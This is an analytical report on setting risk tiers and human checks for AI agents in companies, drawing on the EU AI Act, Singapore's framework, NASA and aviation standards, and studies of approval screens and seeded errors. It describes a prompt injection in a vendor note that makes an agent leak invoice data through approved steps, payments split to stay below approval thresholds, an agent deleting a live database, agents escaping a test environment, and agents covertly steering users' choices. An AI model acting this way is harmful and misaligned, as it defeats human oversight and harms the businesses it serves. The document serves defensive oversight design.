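As of December 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They will start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

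The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, not companies' finances. An agent that pays suppliers would therefore normally be minimal risk, even at $200,000 a payment, while one that ranks job applicants for a small shop would be high-risk. This is reasonable for a law, but a company that used the Act's tiers would put its own payments in the lowest tier.

### Singapore's framework and one company's tiers

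IMDA leaves organizations to set their own tiers. Its framework lists factors that make an error worse, including access to sensitive data, the ability to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. It also lists factors that make an error more likely, such as a complex task, exposure to outside websites, or several agents working together.

The framework also describes four levels of human involvement:

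1. A person approves every action.
2. A person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can step in at any time.
3. A person approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.
4. A person watches, and may audit the agent's actions afterward.

IMDA's example of tiering is Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

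| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to live software | Nothing |

This scheme is sensible, and Dayos audits even its lowest tier. But password resets, which Dayos considers fully reversible, probably don't belong in that tier. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent has given the new password to an impostor, another reset won't undo the exposure of files the impostor has already read.

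### NASA's mission classes

NASA sorts its robotic missions into four classes by how much risk it will tolerate. Under the current rules (NASA, 2024), Class A has the lowest risk tolerance and is usually for very complex missions of very high priority, while Class D has the highest tolerance. The classes don't cover crewed vehicles, so they wouldn't have applied to the space shuttle.

*Risk classification modernization* (Leitner, 2023) summarizes what each class typically involves. Jesse Leitner was then a chief engineer for safety and mission assurance at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

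| Class | Example | Backup systems | Government inspections | NASA's role on boards that review problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | James Webb Space Telescope | Full | Extensive | Votes on everything |
| B | OSIRIS-REx, an asteroid mission | For most functions | Extensive | Votes on major matters |
| C | TESS, a planet-hunting telescope | For selected functions | Limited | Takes part |
| D | NICER, an X-ray instrument | Mostly none | Minimal | Takes part |

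Projects are expected to follow these practices but can depart from them if they explain why. Some rules apply in every class, including those on reporting accidents and close calls, limiting orbital debris and handling nuclear material. An equivalent rule for agents would require staff to report every near miss, even in calendar work, so that the payments team would hear about the confused surnames.

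### Software in aircraft

DO-178C, a civil aviation standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Engineers assign software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
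| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level C tests must run every statement in the program. Level B tests must also make every decision come out each possible way. Level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

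Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives. The main difference is that Level A, the highest-stakes level, requires an independent check by someone other than the author on 12 more of them.

Software levels depend on severity, not on how often the software has failed, so a program that has run for years without an error doesn't drop to a lower level. This prevents one way a good record could loosen the checks. IMDA's approach combines severity with likelihood, so an organization using it could move payments down a tier because its agent seems reliable, even though the possible loss hasn't changed.

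### What an agent is for and what it can reach

The European Commission describes the AI Act as rules for specific uses of AI, and the Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose. Classifying by purpose makes sense for a program that only scores loan applications, but it works less well for an agent, which can use any tool or login it finds. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database, yet if it had been classified by its task, it would have counted as low-risk until then.

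IMDA's factors are better in this respect because they include the systems and data an agent can access. The Goddard center also has a useful category, which Leitner calls "Do No Harm", for small payloads that fall outside the ordinary classes. These payloads can fail completely without NASA declaring a mishap, but they must not damage whatever carries them, such as the International Space Station. A calendar agent could have a similar status. The company would accept a wrong meeting time but would still have to make sure the agent couldn't access the payments database.

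Classifying every agent by the most serious thing it can reach would create a lot of extra work. A general office agent can often reach almost everything, so a company would end up checking its calendar entries as carefully as its payments. The company can label the agent correctly without this extra work only if it first limits what the agent can reach.

### Uses that outgrow their labels

Suppose a shop manager uses an agent to put staff shifts in a calendar. After a few months, the manager asks it to give the busiest shifts to the employees with the best sales. The agent is now allocating work according to people's behavior, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Under the Act, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose like this takes on the provider's duties. But the manager has only typed a different request, and may not realize that the company's legal duties have changed.

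The grace period for older systems has a similar weakness. A provider with a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. However, an agent's work can become much more serious without any change to its design.

NASA can change a mission's risk class during planning, in consultation with its chief engineer and head of safety. That may be enough for a space telescope, but an AI agent can be given a new job after planning, with a single typed sentence.

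One alternative is to adjust an agent's freedom as its task changes. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the report by Bengio and colleagues on AI safety research and managing agents, recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. If the task grows, someone has to explicitly authorize the additional access, rather than rely on broad permissions granted at deployment. Under this rule, the calendar agent would have to stop and ask before opening the sales records, giving the manager a chance to notice that the use had changed.

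This helps only when a more serious use needs more access. If the sales figures were already in the calendar, the agent could rank the employees without asking for more access. The person who authorizes the access may also be the manager who wants the job done.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A company can also assign tiers to individual actions, so that an agent can make small payments on its own but needs approval for large ones. The agent can then do something forbidden through a series of allowed steps. If it needs approval only for payments above $10,000, it can pay a fraudulent supplier $9,000 22 times, for a total of $198,000.

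*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such combinations. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

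Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, six of them legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions. Some violations were visible in the request itself, while spotting others required knowing the earlier steps.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
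|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

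Half of the study's requests were unsafe, which must be far more than most offices see. If only 10 in every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the best screen would stop about three more unsafe requests than the simplest one, but it would also lead people to reject about 58 more legitimate requests. That is a good trade if an unsafe request could cost $200,000, but a very bad one for calendar entries. In practice, people would probably miss a larger share of the unsafe requests than they did in the study, because rare errors are easier to miss.

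Hossain and colleagues also built software that tracks where the contents of each file came from and compares the combined effect of an agent's actions with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and the number of legitimate jobs it finished fell only from 104 to 100. When the records of the agent's actions were incomplete, only 76.7% of legitimate jobs got through. The software seems promising for companies that log everything, but the tests used scripted attacks on two small models.

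### Who chooses the tier

At Dayos, moving a type of request from tier 2 to tier 1 means that an engineer no longer has to approve each one. If an approval takes ten minutes, a team with 300 such requests a month would save 50 hours, while another department might have to deal with any extra errors. The team therefore has a reason to describe its requests as minor, and it may believe that they are.

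Under the AI Act, a provider whose system is on the list of sensitive uses can conclude that it isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document this assessment before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, but the provider doesn't need their approval first.

The July amendment also says that AI intended only for convenience or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function, and that the provider determines what a system is intended for. But a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by describing the system's purpose that way, because a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

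Providers could classify downward, but none of this shows that they do. Leitner mentions the opposite temptation, since some teams describe their payloads as Class D when they belong in the less demanding "Do No Harm" category. A higher class may sound more important, but an office team gains little prestige from calling its calendar agent high-risk, so the pressure there is probably to classify downward.

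NASA gives the final choice of class to the senior official in charge of that type of mission, rather than to the project manager, and requires the official to justify it in writing. This is better than letting a team classify itself, although the same official is also responsible for cost and schedule. An older version of NASA's software rules settles doubtful cases by assigning the higher class if more than one seems to apply.

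*A New Approach to Mission Classification and Risk Management* (Bordi, Hartman and Scolese, 2018) argues that a classification system is useful only if it gives consistent, reproducible results. A company could test this by asking two people from outside the team to classify the same 50 uses separately. If the two disagree on the tier for a third of the uses, the team's own classification probably depends a lot on what the team wants.

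### Tests that count as harmless

People often put testing in the lowest tier, or in no tier at all. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a system goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. This exemption is reasonable because developers need to find out what a system does before they can document its risks. But it depends on tests staying inside the test environment, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs and into Hugging Face's live servers.

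The checking rule also applies to tests. Suppose one test run in a thousand lets an agent reach a live system, where it does $1 million of damage on average. The expected loss is $1,000 per run, so monitoring that prevents 70% of the damage is worth up to $700 per run. The expected loss depends on how likely the agent is to reach a live system and how much damage it could do there, not on whether the run is called a test.

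### The same people in every tier

Even if a company puts every use in the right tier, the same person may check work from several tiers in one day. A clerk might skim 400 calendar entries in the morning and approve three large payments in the afternoon. The company can require the clerk's approval for each payment, but it can't easily ensure that the clerk doesn't skim the payments too.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a machine. But that duty applies to one system at a time, so it doesn't cover the calendar agent on which the same person may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve".

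The Aerospace Corporation (2011) found that NASA's contractors had to respond to requests for missions in different risk classes without enough guidance on how the classes differed. Leitner describes the differences as "more psychological" and cultural than quantitative. If that's right, we might expect relaxed practices to spread from missions in the less strict classes to missions in the stricter ones.

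The best counterexample in Leitner's account is Swift, a Class C space telescope that NASA launched in 2004. It was Goddard's first mission to use a large share of ordinary commercial parts, about 40%. People at the time thought it would be lucky to last two years. It was still working after 17, and apart from one cooler that didn't work from the start, none of its parts had failed. According to Leitner, no other mission had copied the approach, and colleagues often played down the results or ignored them. Goddard still considered parts of that grade high-risk.

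So a relaxed practice had a very good record for 17 years and still didn't spread. This is evidence against the idea that success on less important work always loosens standards elsewhere. But it is only one mission, and Leitner was arguing for more use of commercial parts, so he had a reason to emphasize how stubborn his colleagues were. The example is also about choosing parts, which engineers write down and review, while a clerk's attention leaves no such record.

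Strict practices may cross between classes more easily. Leitner warns against using stricter practices than a mission's class recommends, because they can take money and time away from testing and fixing problems. Leitner and Hyde's *Modernizing NASA's Risk Classification System* traces the system to a time when every new mission was one of a kind. NASA then relied on very detailed controls over individual parts and, to some extent, rejected commercial practices. Those habits apparently lasted longer than the conditions that justified them.

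Swift offers limited reassurance about agents because NASA started with strict practices and found them hard to relax, even where relaxing them might have been sensible. A company that follows the usual advice on agents starts with loose checks on minor tasks. If organizations tend to keep the habits they begin with, the tendency that preserved NASA's standards could also make the company's checks hard to tighten.

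## Measures that keep relaxed checking out of serious uses

If checks are hard to tighten later, a company should set up strict ones before an agent starts serious work. The checks it needs depend on what is likely to carry over from earlier uses. A separate login for payments stops an old calendar permission from applying to them, but it won't help if the clerk who approves payments has stopped reading the requests.

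| Measure | What it keeps from carrying over | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logins and expiring permissions | Fixed arrangements | Engineering practice in cars and aircraft |
| Fewer approval prompts | Inattention | An experiment with a simulated AI agent |
| Planned confirmations in long tasks | Inattention | An experiment with simulated AI agents, mainly on time saved |
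| Practice with failures | Inattention | An experiment with an older kind of automation |
| Seeded errors | Inattention | Airport screening, plus Anthropic's one-off test of approval prompts |
| A separate reliability estimate for each kind of task | Misplaced trust | Experiments that show the problem but don't test this remedy |
| Written conditions for promotion, and near-miss reports | Lowered standards | Practice in aviation and spaceflight |

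None of this evidence measures carry-over itself. The case for each measure is that it blocks one way for carry-over to happen.

### Walls between tiers

A car's seat heating and brakes may share a computer. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars, lets software with different safety ratings share hardware if engineers can show "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one program can't spread to another and make it unsafe. A seat-heating program could interfere with the brake software by using up processor time, overwriting its memory or sending it bad data. If engineers can't rule this out, they have to develop the seat-heating program to the same standard as the brake software.

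Aircraft engineers use partitioning for the same purpose. Each program gets its own memory and its own slots of processor time, so a faulty cabin-lighting program can't take either from the flight controls. Under DO-178C, the software that enforces the partitions must meet the same assurance requirements as the most critical program it protects.

A company can treat its agents the same way. The calendar agent gets a login that opens only calendars, and it runs on a computer that holds no other access tokens. The payments agent gets its own login and settings, with nothing copied from a template. Every permission expires when the trial ends or the agent gets a new kind of job. Under this rule, a blanket permission for Python commands from a March trial would have expired before the finance team started using the agent in September. The system that issues the logins belongs in the top tier,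 even though it makes no payments itself.

These measures mostly add delay and paperwork, since someone has to set up each login and renew each permission. Renewal will fail as a safeguard if people do it with one click. Separate logins will also fail if a payments token is stored where the calendar agent can find it, as the token for web domains was at PocketOS.

Bad data can get past separate logins too. A calendar agent could copy false bank details from an email into a meeting note, and the payments agent might later read the note and use those details. Engineers can list in advance what a seat-heating program will send to other programs, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent. These methods therefore probably give weaker protection in an office than in a car.

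### Fewer prompts, and better ones

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). One remedy is for agents to ask only about risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as the only approach that promises both little fatigue and good security, but found no product using it.

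In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a similar measure. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

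One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

| | User decides every action | AI model screens first | User sets standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
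| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The second group rejected slightly less of the overreach it saw, which is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. However, 18 prompts in about ten minutes probably don't tire anyone, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a company cut hundreds of prompts a day to a handful. Participants also had none of their own money or messages at risk.

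The standing rules did worst because people mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules) and then approved two-thirds of the overreach when asked. It isn't clear why they approved more than people in the other groups. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, so they may already have been different.

"Never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach without requiring anyone's attention. No task that day required private data, yet only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for access to it. A company can make that choice for its staff. If a calendar agent has no reason to read bank records, it shouldn't be able to ask for permission to read them. The company can then reserve prompts for irreversible actions that are sometimes right.

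*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. This seems sensible, since Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen gave them more information. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and found that participants spotted errors faster and felt more confident, with no meaningful change in accuracy. A company that changes its prompts should therefore measure how many errors people catch rather than whether they like the new screen.

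### Where to stop a long task

Some agent tasks run to dozens of steps, and a person can't confirm every one. *When Should Users Check?* models where to put the confirmations, based on how people in a small pilot study dealt with errors. They looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They corrected it, and the agent redid the work from there. If the user has confirmed step i and will next confirm step j, the expected time to finish the task is

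T(i, j) = C + P × R(j) + Σ Qₘ × [F + R(m − 1)].

C is the time a confirmation takes, P is the chance that all the steps from i to j are right, and R(j) is the time needed to finish the task after step j. Qₘ is the chance that the first error comes at step m, and F is the time to find it, correct it and redo the work. Confirming less often saves time on confirmations but makes F larger. Calculating backward from the last step gives the schedule that takes the least time.

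In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, the model's confirmation schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

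The model includes only time, so a wrong stapler in a shopping cart and a wrong $200,000 payment count equally if both take 20 seconds to redo. In the model, people also confirm a step after the agent has taken it, which is too late for a payment. The researchers suggest adding compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A company could use the model's schedule for steps it can reverse and require confirmation just before any step it can't undo.

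Even then, the person may look and miss the error. The model assumes that a confirmation always reveals any error, but in the pilot study people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

### Practice with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment on whether people watch an automated system more closely after seeing it fail. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of ten faults during training.

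In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice the aid's first missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail. By the second missed fault, the difference had nearly disappeared (22% and 18%). The first group had apparently learned the same lesson from the first miss, but in real use, learning this way could mean losing a payment.

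The warning alone worked poorly, which fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that instructions don't prevent automation bias. But practice helped only with the kind of failure the students had practiced on. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had instead seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful for missed alarms.

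A clerk who has seen a calendar agent confuse surnames is therefore not ready for an invoice with fraudulent bank details. Before the agent starts paying suppliers, the clerk should practice on fake invoices that contain the errors the company most fears. This needn't take long, since the students trained with the aid for an hour. How long the benefit lasts is unknown, because the students were tested straight after the training. Dissanayake and colleagues studied programmers who may have become less alert after a single success, so one session is probably not enough.

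### Seeded errors

A company can keep reviewers in practice on the job by planting errors in an agent's work, which also shows how many errors the reviewers catch. Airports have done this for decades. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and the screener learns immediately whether a suspected weapon was one of the added pictures. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of them.

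In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million seeded images and 728 screeners. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the seeded images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

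Seeded errors therefore seem to measure something real, but they overstate how well people perform. Screeners caught a larger share of seeded images than of real items. An earlier study had found that about a third of such images at one airport looked unrealistic. An office could easily make the same mistake by planting invoices with absurd amounts, which anyone would catch. Seeded errors should resemble silent defects, such as one changed digit in a familiar supplier's account number.

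Seeding can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters on a screen. When the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained a target, students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary searches, with detection rising from 68% to 76% in one experiment. But detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra searches. The extra searches made up about a sixth or more of the total in the experiments that gave full counts. A company that plants errors in only 1% of an agent's work could measure how well its checkers catch errors, but perhaps not improve their detection much.

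AI companies could use the method on their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of agents' activity at two leading laboratories. Outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors there, but nobody has run a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The paper proposes such a test. It also suggests planting flawed proposals from agents to see how often the people in charge reject them.

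### What 60 seeded errors can tell a manager

Suppose a reviewer approves 200 of an agent's actions a day, and the company plants errors in 1% of them. That makes two a day, or 60 in 30 working days. If the reviewer catches a share h of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(h × (1 − h) / 60).

The margin is widest when h is 50%, at about 13 percentage points. At 90% it is about 8 points.

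Suppose the agent pays $6,000 invoices, 2% of the payments contain real errors, and the company has been assuming that a check catches 70% of them. In 30 days the agent makes 120 real errors. If seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, a reviewer who catches 90% of the seeded errors lets 12 real ones through, which costs $72,000, while a reviewer who catches 50% lets 60 through, which costs $360,000.

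If the reviewer scores 90%, the manager should keep the review as it is, because it catches errors, and look at the six seeded errors the reviewer missed. If four of them involved changed bank details, the reviewer has a weakness that the average doesn't show. The manager should also make the seeded errors harder. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

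At a measured detection rate of 50%, the true rate is probably between 37% and 63%, so even the top of that range is below the assumed 70%. The manager should stop relying on this review alone, have a second person check the largest invoices, and postpone any plan to give the agent more freedom. At $500 a day, a second reviewer would cost $15,000 over 30 days, while raising detection from 50% to 90% would save $288,000.

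The manager also needs to know why the reviewer missed half the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted wrong figures, such as transposed digits. The reviewer could look up one line of the source at a time. With one lookup it caught about a third of the errors, and with enough lookups to cover every line it caught them all. A human reviewer who likewise catches the errors in the invoices they open, but opens only half of them, probably needs more time, while one who opens every invoice and still misses the errors needs training. The company can tell which problem it has only if it records which invoices the reviewer opened.

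Sixty seeded errors are enough to tell a 90% catch rate from a 50% one, but not to detect small changes. A fall from 90% to 80% between one 30-day period and the next could easily be due to chance.

### A new record for each kind of task

To stop trust from carrying over from one kind of task to another, a company can show reviewers how often the agent has been right on the kind of task they are reviewing. *When Should Users Check?* suggests keeping this estimate up to date by counting successes and failures separately for each type of step.

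A company has to restart its count of an agent's successes and errors when the agent moves to a new kind of task. Suppose the agent gets 10 of its first 100 payments wrong, a success rate of 90%. If the company had carried over a record of 3,000 calendar tasks without errors, the ten errors would barely lower the estimate, to 99.7%.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may click "allow" repeatedly when they are tired or behind schedule, so approvals shouldn't count as successes. Estimating an agent's success rate accurately therefore takes staff time.

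Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much checking an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Reviewers may not change their behavior after seeing an estimate, since people were slow to revise their beliefs in the experiment with one AI and three tasks.

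### Deciding when to promote an agent

Standards slip most easily when people compare each new request with the last one they approved. A company can prevent some of this by writing down, before the first trial, what an agent must do to move to a higher tier. For invoice payments, the conditions might be:

1. Staff have checked 300 payments that the agent prepared and found no errors, which puts its failure rate below about 1%.
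2. Reviewers catch at least 80% of the seeded errors in payments.
3. The agent has a new login and no permissions from its old job.
4. The person who approves the promotion doesn't benefit from the time it saves.
5. The approval lapses if the developer replaces the model or the agent's job changes.

The numbers are only illustrative, but an organization has to set them before anyone wants an exception. The agent shouldn't write the case for its own promotion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor, though that figure would be more informative if we knew how often they would have chosen that option anyway. The fourth condition follows a recommendation by Mitchell and colleagues that the person who oversees an agent should not be among those who gain when its work is approved.

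Checking 300 payments at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. A company that makes five $200,000 payments a year would need 60 years to reach 300, so it should keep a person checking every one, which would take less than an hour a year.

Near-miss reports from the lower tiers should also inform the higher ones. In the United States, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A company could similarly ask staff to report harmless agent errors and blame no one for missing them.

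A near-miss report should describe what could have gone wrong, since a near miss described only as harmless tends to reassure people. For example, a report that says "The agent confused two people with the same name and could do the same with two suppliers" gives the payments team something to test. The company also has to spot-check some calendar entries, or it will find few near misses to report.

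### When strict rules backfire

All these sign-offs could tire reviewers and make the problem worse. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study in which busy X-ray screeners began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the queue grew as approval of agents' work rose.

This is a good reason to avoid rules like Amazon's reported one on AI-assisted changes, which would have added sign-offs to trivial work. A company that wants careful checks on payments should first remove prompts from calendar work and also limit how long anyone reviews without a break. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed positions about every 20 minutes.

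Planting errors takes time and may make staff trust the company less. A reviewer who checks 200 actions in an eight-hour day would spend about five minutes on two planted errors, and someone also has to write them. The company must make sure that a planted error the reviewer misses can't go through as a real payment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the results are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance, and that people may learn to meet the target without doing the job better.

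The scores are also a weak basis for punishing individuals, because they partly reflect luck. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 seeded images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Their formula gives a reliability of about 0.58 for 60 images, so luck would account for over 40% of the variation. A company should tell staff in advance that it plants errors and use the results mainly to judge the workload and the screen.

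Strict rules may also push people toward tools the company hasn't approved. There is some sign of this in the reports of trouble with users' files, where people turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. An employee who can't do that in the company's agent may install another at home. The best protection is probably to make the approved agent quick and convenient for minor work, so that few people want another. Separate logins also help, because an unapproved agent has no access to payments unless an employee gives it their own password.
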